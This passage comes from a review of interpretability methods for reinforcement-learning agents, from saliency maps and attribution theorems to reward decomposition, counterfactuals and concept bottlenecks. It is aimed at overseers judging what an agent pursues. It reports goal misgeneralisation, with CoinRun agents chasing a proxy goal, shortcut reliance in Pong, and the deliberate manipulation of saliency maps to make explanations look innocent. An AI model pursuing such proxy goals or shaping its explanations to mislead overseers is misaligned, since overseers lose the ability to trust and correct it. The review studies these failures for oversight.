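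Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but cannot explain it on their own. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André object that a failed prediction could mean either that the map misrepresents the agent or that the person read too much into an accurate map. The objection is fair in the case of the tunnel, since "the agent aims at tunnels" goes well beyond "these pixels affect the action scores". But it does little to help someone who has only the map and so cannot tell which error occurred.

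### Scrambling the network

Another kind of test requires no interpretation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change when the network loses that learning. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and drew a new map each time. In a second check, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise the wrong answers. For example, if a method drew the same map for a network trained on medical scans with random diagnoses as for one trained on the correct diagnoses, the map could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

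Plain gradients passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers the researchers scrambled. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any learning.

Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the actual one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images. After the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, even though the signs of the scores were soon unrelated to the original ones. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken the scrambled network's map for a sensible explanation.

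A method can fail these checks because of the test images, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a scrambled one may both produce maps of that object because there is little else to highlight. When the paper used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. Passing is also weak evidence, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still misrepresent how the network uses its input.

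Huber and colleagues applied the weight-scrambling check to five perturbation methods on agents trained to play four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each game. Most maps changed, as they should. The main exception was the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer directly sets the action scores. Covering regions in black instead of blurring them made no real difference. Counting only the change in the chosen action's score, instead of pooling the changes for all actions, largely fixed the problem. This supports the criticism that led Puri and colleagues to design SARFA.

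### Disagreement between methods

Huber and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted pixels mattered most to the agent. They hid the whole screen, then uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the agent's output should rise early, which gives a large area under the curve. They hid pixels with either black or random noise. They also measured two outputs, the forecast for the chosen action and that action's advantage over the average action. These are some of their results for *Ms. Pac-Man*, where higher is better:

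| Map | Forecast, black | Forecast, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (black patches) | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| SARFA (black circles) | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| RISE (random masks) | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

The occlusion map scored almost six times as high as a random map when the pixels were hidden with black, but lower than a random map when they were hidden with noise. SARFA was the best at finding what affected the choice of action with black and the worst with noise. The scores also varied widely from state to state. No method did well on all four measures. The methods that blurred the screen to depend less on a choice of colour were also sensitive to how the pixels were hidden.

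Part of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. None of the SARFA maps Huber and colleagues examined for *Ms. Pac-Man* highlighted the score display, while maps from the other methods often did. A high score suggests that the game is going well, so it can affect the forecast, but a player doesn't need it to choose a direction. The choice between black and noise is harder to justify, because nobody inspecting an agent wants to know how it responds to black squares in particular.

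The same difficulty arises outside games. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, notes that the results of such tests depend on the size of the pieces removed, what replaces them and which of the classifier's outputs the researcher measures. With so many settings, a researcher can adjust a method until its maps look reasonable. Huber and colleagues warn that this may produce convincing maps that do not match the agent's reasoning.

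### The impossibility theorems

Better settings can't solve every problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on all methods that meet two conditions. The first is completeness, which is the efficiency condition on Shapley values under another name:

Σ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(X)]

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the case being explained, φⱼ is the score of feature *j*, and the average is over a set of comparison cases. The second condition is linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score must depend only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley values that the SHAP package computes meet both conditions.

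Suppose someone wants to use a feature's score to infer how the output would change if that feature moved a little from its present value. The theorems make two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and some comparison cases lie outside the range of interest.
- The models under consideration are flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually are.

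Under these assumptions, any score is compatible with any behaviour inside the range. An invented example shows why. Three triage agents see only a patient's age and give the patient's probability of being seen first. In this case, the patient is 70. Because age is the only feature, completeness requires the score for age to equal the output for this patient minus the average output.

| Agent | Output at 65 | Output at 70 | Output at 75 | Average output | Score for age |
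|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Being slightly older would help the patient under agent A, hurt the patient under agent B and make no difference under agent C. All three agents have the same score because they can treat much younger patients differently, in whatever way keeps the average at 0.3. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell which agent is in use.

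Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a limit on hypothesis tests. Let the hypothesis be that the output rises with age near 70, and the alternative that it falls. A test's specificity is the probability that it accepts the hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the hypothesis when the alternative is true, each taken for the least favourable model. For any test that uses only the attribution,

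specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin does equally well, since it gives 0.5 for each. So a positive score does not show that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not show that the feature has no effect. People do draw such conclusions. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

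The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might work better on the networks people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to guess which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other methods that use only the network's behavior near the input being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

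The theorems do not apply in several situations. If the model is linear, the common methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change, the gradient is reliable because it measures only the slope at that point. A field with only two values, such as insurance status, does not meet the first assumption, but even then agents with different rules can receive identical scores.

The most general escape is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose a model's output can't change faster than some known rate *L*, and the aim is to detect a change of size ε while a feature varies over a range set by δ. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that tries *n* random values of the feature. It never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

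1 − (1 − 2ε / *L*δ)ⁿ

If the fraction 2ε / *L*δ is 0.1, then 22 trials give a sensitivity of about 90 per cent. The number needed rises steeply when features have to vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten pixels that might contain a watermark. That is feasible, but testing a whole screen this way is not, so the investigator needs some idea of where to look.

Correlated features create a separate problem for rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows, with a proof checked in Lean, that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The result requires only that equally good models can rely on different features. For example, two hospitals could train triage agents on the same records, and one agent might learn to use severity while the other used insurance. Faithful rankings would put the two features in opposite orders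 for the two agents, so a ranking that stayed the same would be wrong about one of them. The result rules out a single answer to which feature matters for triage, but it leaves open which feature a particular agent uses, which is what an overseer needs to know.

The errors discussed so far were unintentional. But if the same score can accompany very different behaviour, whoever controls a model can also deliberately make its explanations look innocent. Adebayo and colleagues mention earlier studies that manipulated saliency maps, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites others in which imperceptible changes to the input altered the map. An innocent-looking attribution is therefore weak evidence when it comes from a party with something to hide. An overseer dealing with such a party needs to be able to run the agent on cases the overseer chooses.

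### Using maps to find hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still recommend saliency maps for exploration. In their *Amidar* experiment, for example, few people would think to alter the score display unless a map had drawn their attention to it. A map takes seconds to produce and can narrow thousands of possible interventions to a few worth trying. Experiments with those interventions will then show whether the hypothesis suggested by the map is wrong.

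Beylier and colleagues extended this use by studying how maps change during training. They add up the saliency on each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and average it over a fixed set of about 50 inputs. They call each object's share the agent's "attention" and track it over training as an attention trajectory. Because the inputs stay the same, any change in the shares comes from the network.

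The *Breakout* experiment compared four learning algorithms. DQN and QR-DQN are forms of Q-learning that store and reuse past experience, while A2C and PPO learn from fresh experience. All four types of agent first shifted attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle, before their scores had improved much. DQN and QR-DQN agents later returned to the bricks, which ended up with about 60 per cent of their attention, compared with about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO.

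The researchers then recoloured the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while A2C and PPO agents played as well as before. Recolouring the wall and the score display, which the agents had paid little attention to, did not measurably affect any of them. QR-DQN and PPO had reached similar scores in the normal game, so nobody could have told from reward alone which was vulnerable. When Beylier and colleagues gave DQN agents a smaller store of past experience, the agents paid less attention to the bricks and coped better with the new colours.

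A second experiment added an extra ball to *Pong*. Hitting or missing it earned nothing, but agents continued to give it some attention. When they could reach only one of the two balls, they mostly went for the one that had received more attention, though they still sometimes chased the worthless one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the pattern. These trials confirmed the habit shown in the map, which the designers had not intended.

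These results are the best evidence here that attributions can reflect what a policy responds to. All four methods that Beylier and colleagues tried indicated that DQN and QR-DQN agents relied heavily on the bricks, so the results do not depend on one method. The methods differed more in how much relevance they assigned. In the *Pong* variants, layer-wise relevance propagation put most of its scores on the objects, while the other three put more than 60 per cent on the background.

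Attention shares can also be misleading. Doubling the size of the ball raised its share of attention even in an untrained network. Researchers must also decide in advance which objects to count, so they could miss a policy's reliance on, for example, the distance between two objects.

Another of their experiments gives weaker support. A simulated arm that pressed coloured buttons seemed to rely more on its sense of its own position than on sight. The researchers suspected that the arm had memorised where the buttons were, so they trained new agents with buttons that moved. Those agents attended more to the buttons, which is consistent with memorisation in the original agents. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have tested this directly.

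### Newer tests on robots

Saulières notes that most experiments with saliency maps on agents have used Atari games. Recent work has turned to vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Zhang, Xu and colleagues were concerned in *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) that such robots might be acting on memorised associations. Earlier studies had found that the models' attention weights fell mainly on irrelevant regions, and that their actions stayed similar even with the camera images completely masked.

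Zhang and colleagues replace random patches of the image with blurred copies and measure the squared change in the robot's predicted action. They repeat this many times, and each patch's score is the average change when it was among those blurred. They then take the patches that make up most of the total score and calculate what share of them show things irrelevant to the task, such as the wall or a reflection. This share is called the nuisance mass ratio. They report that their scores are more faithful than those of existing methods, and that the ratio predicts how well a robot copes with unfamiliar conditions. The second finding matters more for an overseer, because it links the scores to behaviour that anyone can observe.

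The method scores each moment of a recorded expert demonstration separately. In a real run, a different movement changes what the camera records next, and the robot may correct a small error or make it worse. Kim and Park (*IMPACT-VLA*, 2026) therefore let the simulation continue after each intervention. They divide a successful run into phases at points where the robot's movements change markedly. In a given phase, they replace an input, for example a camera's image with an average image or the instruction with empty text. They then let the robot finish the run and record whether it succeeds. They use Shapley values to divide the credit for success among the combinations of input and phase.

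In 25 of 30 tasks, the most important input changed from one phase to another, so a single score for "the camera" would have been misleading. The method identified the information needed for the task more faithfully than a measure of the immediate change in action. However, Kim and Park judged faithfulness by how the whole run turned out, which is what their method measures, so their method had an advantage in this comparison. When the robot lost an early input, later inputs that partly duplicated it served as backups and became about 3.3 times as valuable. Sometimes the robot completed the task without returning to its original path, so an input could change the robot's movements considerably without determining whether the task succeeded.

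Newer methods therefore do better than the ones they were compared with, mainly because they test more of a change's consequences. They also need a lot of computation. With four inputs and three phases, Kim and Park's procedure takes more than 1,600 simulated runs to explain one execution. Both methods still feed the robot artificial images, so part of Atrey and colleagues' objection still applies. Kim and Park's scores also explain the robot's success rather than its choice of action. If a robot reached the right shelf by passing too close to a child, the scores could show which camera it needed to get there. To learn whether the child affected its route, someone would have to run the scene again without the child.

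## Can an explanation show which aims or values decided?

Suppose an investigator has established that the triage agent responds to insurance status. The agent might be using insurance to predict who will benefit from treatment or who will pay. A hospital would want to know which. Several post-hoc methods are meant to describe what an agent is pursuing, using its forecasts of reward, its behaviour over time or its responses to altered situations.

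### Splitting the expected reward

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of an agent that swerves in a racing game. It may have swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid the penalty for hitting an obstacle, and a single forecast of total reward cannot show which. But designers often build a reward by adding up separate parts. Reward decomposition keeps the parts separate, so that the agent learns one forecast for each component *c*:

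Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ Q𝒸(*s*, *a*)

To explain why the agent prefers action *a*₁ to action *a*₂, the method subtracts one set of forecasts from the other:

Δ𝒸 = Q𝒸(*s*, *a*₁) − Q𝒸(*s*, *a*₂)

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the resulting list a reward difference explanation. Positive entries favour the chosen action and negative entries count against it.

Imagine a triage agent whose designers reward it for survival and penalise it for waiting times and cost. It must treat either patient A or patient B first, and its forecasts are as follows:

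| | Survival | Waiting | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat A first | 6.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 |
| Treat B first | 4.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| Difference (B − A) | −2.0 | +0.5 | +2.5 | +1.0 |

The agent treats B first, although treating A first has the better forecast for survival.

A list of differences is hard to read when there are many components, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation as the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. B's only disadvantage is 2.0 on survival. Its advantage of 2.5 on cost outweighs that alone, but its advantage of 0.5 on waiting does not, so the minimal sufficient explanation is cost. The method also identifies the disadvantages that made those advantages necessary, in this case survival. In other words, B's lower treatment cost outweighed A's better survival prospects. Most people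 would immediately see this as a moral choice, and many would object to it.

Cost also passes the test for an operative reason, because without the cost forecasts A would total 5.0 and B 3.5, and the agent would treat A first. Without the waiting forecasts, the agent would still treat B first, by 3.5 to 3.0.

But a minimal sufficient explanation can fail this test. If B had an advantage of 3.0 on cost and 3.0 on waiting, either alone would outweigh the 2.0 on survival, so removing only one would not change the decision. The method breaks such ties alphabetically, so it would report cost and omit waiting. An overseer is better off with the full list, because anyone can then redo the sum with any component left out.

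Reward decomposition has revealed priorities that surprised an agent's developers. In *Lunar Lander*, a simulated rocket earns 100 points for landing safely and loses 100 for crashing. It also collects shaping rewards, small extra rewards that guide learning, such as those for approaching the landing pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the shaping rewards for speed and distance governed almost every decision they examined, although they had expected the danger of crashing to dominate near the pad. The agents landed safely and consistently, so their results did not reveal these priorities.

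### Do the components make the decision?

A breakdown of reward gives the agent's reasons only if the agent uses it to choose. In drQ, the algorithm that Juozapaitis and colleagues favour, the agent adds up its forecasts for each component of reward and takes the action with the highest total. Changing a forecast can therefore change the action.

The forecasts should also be right about what the agent will go on to do. After each step, drQ finds the next action with the highest total, *a*⁺, and moves every component's forecast towards

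*r*𝒸 + γ Q𝒸(*s′*, *a*⁺)

where *r*𝒸 is the reward just received for that component. Every component thus learns to predict the results of the policy that the agent actually follows. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the forecasts converge to the correct values when the agent keeps a separate entry for each state and action. The proof does not extend to neural networks.

An older algorithm, HRA, updates each component as if that component alone would choose all future actions. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and pushed against a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the forecast for gold wrongly included gold that the agent could collect if it kept playing. The breakdown correctly identified why the agent stayed where it was, since the gold forecast gave that choice the highest total. But anyone who read it as a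 prediction would have expected the agent to collect the gold.

Many agents choose actions without comparing forecasts of reward. In an actor-critic agent, one network (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) forecasts reward and helps train the actor. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* splits the critic's forecast into components to help designers find faults. After training, however, the actor can choose actions without the critic.

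The two networks can even favour different outcomes, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent played *CoinRun*, in which a character crosses an obstacle course to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then let the character pass through that wall. The critic's forecast was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there or turned back. Instead, the actor kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

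Fitting component forecasts to a finished policy has the same weakness. The forecasts could accurately predict how many patients will survive under the triage agent that follows insurance, even though they played no part in its choices.

### When the label is wrong

Even in an agent that acts on its components, "survival" is only the designer's name for a stream of rewards. The agent's forecast of those rewards can depend on anything that predicted them in training. In the hospital's records, insurance predicts them as well as severity does. If the survival forecast came to depend on insurance, an uninsured man with crushing chest pain would get a low forecast. The explanation would then show little survival benefit from treating him first. Insurance would not appear in it, so the decision would look like a medical judgement. An overseer can detect this by changing the insurance field and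 checking whether the survival forecast changes, or by computing Shapley values for that forecast alone.

Something similar happened in *CoinRun*. The coin is the only source of reward, so the critic's output is a forecast of coin reward. Yet when Langosco and colleagues compared its output on images with and without a coin, the coin made no discernible difference. The forecast was high near the end of the level whether or not there was a coin.

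When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In another game, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

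A reward breakdown would have no entry for keys, because the designers never rewarded collecting them. It divides expected reward among the designers' categories, so the effects of any other aim the agent has acquired will appear under one of those categories.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why ordinary training can leave such an aim in place. Let α be the share of training situations in which the intended goal and a proxy for it call for different behaviour. Let ε be the shortfall in average return that imperfect training tolerates, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy that training would accept pursues the proxy everywhere. For example, if only one patient in 200 is severe and uninsured or mild and insured, deciding by insurance instead of severity lowers the triage agent's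 average return by at most 0.005. The theorem proves that this outcome is possible but gives no estimate of its likelihood. A survival forecast trained on the same patients has a similar problem, because mistakes about one patient in 200 barely affect its average accuracy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on situations that maximise regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. An agent that ignores severity has high regret on patients for whom the two rules lead to different decisions, so training would concentrate on those patients. The researchers prove that an idealised version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation. In their experiments, existing versions reduced it but did not always prevent it. Developers must also be able to create situations that distinguish the rules and reward them correctly. Even a few such situations may help. Langosco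 and colleagues greatly improved their agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels.

### When the agent expects its reward

Two actions can also differ in when they pay off. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, describe a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down along a row of four coins worth 1 point each. Its forecasts are 3.26 for going up and 3.52 for going down. Temporal reward decomposition replaces each forecast with a list of the rewards expected at each of the next *N* steps, plus an entry for everything later. With rewards losing 5 per cent of their value per step, the lists are:

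| Route | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes offer 4 points, so the drone prefers the coins only because it gets most of them sooner. In a medical agent, a list like this could reveal a preference for modest benefits soon over larger benefits later.

Towers and colleagues applied the method to Atari agents, forecasting rewards 40 steps ahead. In one *Seaquest* position, the forecast showed an earlier reward for firing than for doing nothing, but after that the two forecasts were much the same. The researchers inferred that an agent that did nothing would probably fire a moment later. Confirming this would require letting the game run on, because the method only produces forecasts.

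The agent that produces these lists also uses them to choose its actions. It adds up each list and takes the action with the highest total. An ordinary agent produces only the total, and nobody can recover the list from that, so Towers and colleagues trained new agents with help from the existing ones. In the three games for which they give scores, the new agents scored between 3 and 13 per cent higher than the originals. This suggests that the new agents played slightly differently, so their forecasts may not explain the original agents' choices.

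The lists also don't show what the rewards are for. Towers and colleagues suggest combining them with reward components, which would show both the kind of reward and its timing. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) adds a language model that summarises the lists in plain words for non-experts, though the summary could introduce errors.

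### Behaviours that serve competing objectives

Some agents take the trade-off between objectives as an input. A user might enter weights of 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for saving energy, and the agent adapts its behaviour to them. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) investigates which behaviours produce the resulting balance. The researchers record the agent under one set of weights and cut the recordings into pieces 20 steps long. A program then groups similar pieces into clusters. The researchers train one copy of the agent on all the recordings and further copies on recordings with one cluster left out each time. They then compare how well the copies do on each objective.

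For a simulated two-legged robot with equal weights, the returns were:

| Training recordings | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Cluster 0 consisted of short, slow hops, so it makes sense that a copy trained without them ran faster and used more energy. (The paper's discussion section states this result the wrong way round.) Cluster 2 consisted of long, fast strides, and leaving them out had the opposite effect. But Rajapakse and colleagues describe cluster 1 as fast strides too, and removing it made the robot faster. Perhaps those strides were slower than the ones in cluster 2. Either way, looking at a behaviour did not reliably show which objective it served.

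TREX measures how leaving out some of an agent's recordings affects a newly trained copy of the agent. Any inference from this about which behaviour the original agent relies on is only as good as the copy. For a swimming robot with weights of 0.25 for speed and 0.75 for saving energy, the original agent scored 51 on speed, while the copy trained on all its recordings scored 70. Removing a cluster of recordings never changed the copy's score by more than 20, so the copying error was about as large as the effects being measured.

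The objectives and weights are also given in advance. TREX can suggest how an agent serves those objectives, but it would not identify an unlisted objective as one.

### Ascribing intentions from behaviour

An outsider may not know an agent's reward function. In *Policy Graphs and Intention* (2025), Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues need only recordings of what the agent did. They describe each situation with a few simple facts, such as what the agent is holding, then count how often the agent takes each action in each situation and what happens next. From these counts they build a policy graph, a map of situations joined by actions and their probabilities.

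A human observer then proposes a "desire", which consists of a set of situations and an action to perform in them, such as delivering soup at the counter. The agent's "intention" in situation *s* is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire:

I(*s*) = Σ P(route from *s*) × P(desired action at the end of the route)

The sum covers every route to a situation where the agent could fulfil the desire. The method ascribes an intention only when the probability reaches a threshold set by the observer. A higher threshold makes the ascribed intentions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

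Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested this on *Overcooked*, a game in which two agents cook soup together. In one situation, an agent stood in front of a finished pot of soup, holding a dish. The method ascribed the intention to deliver soup because the probability that the agent would do so was 0.505, just above the threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.51, it would have ascribed none. The agent often gave up in this situation and left the delivery to its partner.

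A probability of success is a doubtful measure of intention for other reasons too. In a different kitchen, one agent spent 80 per cent of its time waiting for its partner to pass it onions. The method found little intention in this behaviour because the agent could not yet do anything towards cooking, but a human observer might well say it was waiting in order to cook. An agent can also reliably bring about a result it isn't pursuing. The triage records would support attributing a desire to see severe patients first just as well as a desire to see insured patients first.

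Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that their graph cannot support reasoning about courses of action that nobody observed, and suggest experiments to fill the gaps. An earlier version, *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), invites users to propose further desires when too much behaviour remains unexplained. Adding desires can explain more of what the agent does, but it cannot distinguish between two desires that fit all the same recordings.

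They also warn that ascribing intentions to opaque agents can be dangerous, but defend the practice as useful. Their argument is reasonable for prediction, since a person sharing a kitchen with a robot mainly needs to know where it is likely to go next. But someone deciding whether to trust the triage agent with unfamiliar patients needs to know which of the two rules it follows.

### The smallest change that alters the choice

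A counterfactual explanation describes how a situation would have to differ for the agent to choose otherwise. *STACHE*, a method by Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), finds such changes by running the policy on altered situations. The user first describes each situation as a list of factors. The distance between two situations is the total difference in their numerical factors, plus 1 for every other factor that differs. The program tries all the situations one unit away, and continues outward from those where the action stays the same. It produces two results:

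- The minimal counterfactuals are the nearest situations in which the agent acts differently.
- The robustness region is the connected set of situations around the original one in which the agent acts the same.

In one experiment, a simulated taxi had to pick up a passenger and drive them to a destination. When a fully trained taxi picked up the passenger, the robustness region contained three situations that differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi by one square or moving the passenger changed the action, as it should. When the taxi was driving south to fetch a passenger, the region contained 125 situations. A half-trained taxi in the same place wrongly drove north, and its region contained only the original situation, so any single change altered its choice.

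This method would quickly show that the triage agent relies on insurance, because changing insurance alone reverses its decision. The search can also find reasons that are each enough without the other, because the program tries combinations of changes when no single change affects the decision.

The search queries the policy itself, so its results are exact for the factors and distances the user has chosen. But if the user leaves out postcode, the search will never vary it, even if it affects the decision. The results also depend on the units. Suppose that either losing insurance or being ten years younger would move a patient down the queue. If age is measured in years, these changes have distances of 1 and 10, so only losing insurance is a minimal counterfactual. If age is measured in decades, both have a distance of 1, so both are minimal.

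Some of the altered situations may be impossible for the agent to reach. The search is also slow when the robustness region is large, and its results are hard to interpret if the factors are raw pixels. Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter search that stops after finding the nearest counterfactuals.

A counterfactual shows which facts a choice depends on, but an investigator must still infer the agent's purpose. To tell two aims apart, the investigator needs a situation in which they call for different actions. Langosco and colleagues created one by letting their agent pass through the wall. Suppose the triage agent also receives a record of advance payments, and an uninsured patient with a minor injury has paid in full. An agent pursuing revenue should see that patient early, while one using insurance as a sign of medical need should not. If insurance is the only relevant fact the agent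 receives, the two aims may lead to the same choice for every possible patient. In that case, no test of the agent's choices could separate the aims, and the investigator would have to examine how the hospital trained the agent or what happens inside its network.

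## Can an agent be built so that its explanation is its reason?

When external tests cannot show what an agent is doing, an investigator would like to read its rule directly. Some researchers build agents with readable rules, so that their explanations are intrinsic rather than post-hoc.

### Readable policies and readable copies

The simplest readable policy is a decision tree. It compares one feature with a number at each branching point and follows the matching branch, until it reaches an action. A program policy is a short piece of code, such as "if the ball is above the paddle, move up; otherwise move down". A program can also do arithmetic or repeat a step, so it can express some rules more compactly than a tree.

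Trees and programs are hard to train directly because most training methods improve a policy by making tiny adjustments to its numbers, and one test can't be swapped for another in small steps. Developers often train a neural network first and then fit a tree to it. VIPER, a widely used algorithm for this, lets the tree act and records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches. It then refits the tree, giving extra weight to situations where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward.

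A tree made this way starts out as a surrogate but can become the decision-maker. Suppose the hospital uses past records to fit a tree to its triage network, and the tree tests severity although the network uses insurance. While the network orders the queue, the tree is a false explanation. If the hospital replaces the network with the tree, the explanation becomes true, because severity now determines who goes first.

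Even when a decision tree makes the decisions itself, the path to a decision can include a test that didn't affect it. For example, a tree might first test whether a patient is over 60, then test insurance on both branches and use the answer in the same way. The path for an insured 70-year-old includes age, though age made no difference. This path would mislead someone who couldn't see from the whole tree that the two branches are identical.

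### The shortcut in *Pong*

A game-playing agent receives pixels, and a tree that tested thousands of individual pixels would be useless to a reader. A concept bottleneck solves this by making the agent translate its input into named concepts before it decides. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built such agents for Atari games and called them SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A SCoBot works in three stages:

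1. An object extractor, ω, turns the most recent frames into a list of objects with properties such as type, position, previous position, size and colour.
2. A set of fixed functions, μ, computes relations between objects, such as the vertical distance between the ball and a paddle, or an object's speed.
3. An action selector, ρ, chooses an action from these relations and properties.

The whole policy is π(*s*) = ρ(μ(ω(*s*))). The researchers first trained a small network as the action selector, then used VIPER to turn it into a decision tree that plays the game. In *Skiing*, for example, one tree steered right because the skier was more than 15 pixels horizontally from the left-hand flag.

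In *Pong*, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Ordinary deep agents, which use one large network to turn pixels into actions, beat the computer opponent easily. Importance maps for these agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agents were tracking the ball and trying to send it past the opponent.

According to its tree, the SCoBot instead chose moves by the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then found that the opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball with a short delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

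Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent's paddle invisible without changing how the opponent played. Both the SCoBots and the deep agents fell to the level of random play. The deep agents failed even to return the ball, although it was still visible.

To remove the shortcut, the researchers deleted the opponent's paddle from the list of objects, so that the action selector could not use it. They call this pruning. The resulting agents could play both versions of the game. These are the average scores, for comparison with −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for a human:

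| Agent | Ordinary *Pong* | Opponent's paddle hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deep agent | 16.4 | About the same as random play |
| SCoBot with all concepts | 17.2 | About the same as random play |
| SCoBot without the opponent's paddle | 17.5 | Still able to play |

The ordinary scores differ by about a point, so they gave no hint of the problem.

Delfosse and colleagues say these results cast doubt on how faithful and how fine-grained the importance maps are. The second criticism is stronger. The maps highlighted the opponent's paddle, and the agents did depend on it. But a highlighted paddle fits both "the agent aims away from its opponent" and "the agent copies its opponent", and people naturally assumed the first. The tree showed which relation the agent used, which left people much less room to assume the more sensible strategy.

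The tree came from a small network, however, so it was not direct evidence about the deep agents. It was not conclusive even about the small network, because the ball and the paddle were so closely correlated that a tree that follows the paddle could imitate a network that follows the ball. The tree did provide a precise hypothesis, which the researchers tested on both kinds of agent by hiding the paddle. A missing paddle might confuse a deep network that does track the ball, but the researchers also used a version in which the paddle stays visible and stands still after returning the ball. They cite the results from both versions as evidence against the maps.

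Pruning worked in *Pong* because only the ball could take the paddle's place. Other tasks will often have more possible substitutes. If the hospital deleted insurance status from its triage agent's concepts, the agent might learn to use postcode instead, and someone would have to read the new tree to find out.

Named concepts also make it easier to write extra rewards, though not necessarily good ones. In *Skiing*, Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded the agent according to its distance from the next pair of flags, and it learned to stop between them. After they added a reward for speed, the agent's score approached a human's.

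### Judging by explicit principles

A tree could list everything that affects a value-laden choice without separating moral considerations from the rest, so some designs give the agent explicit moral reasons. The most transparent of these designs do no learning. Lindner and Möllney's *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* describes a program called HERA that judges whether an action is permissible by checking a logical formula, then derives its explanation from the same formula.

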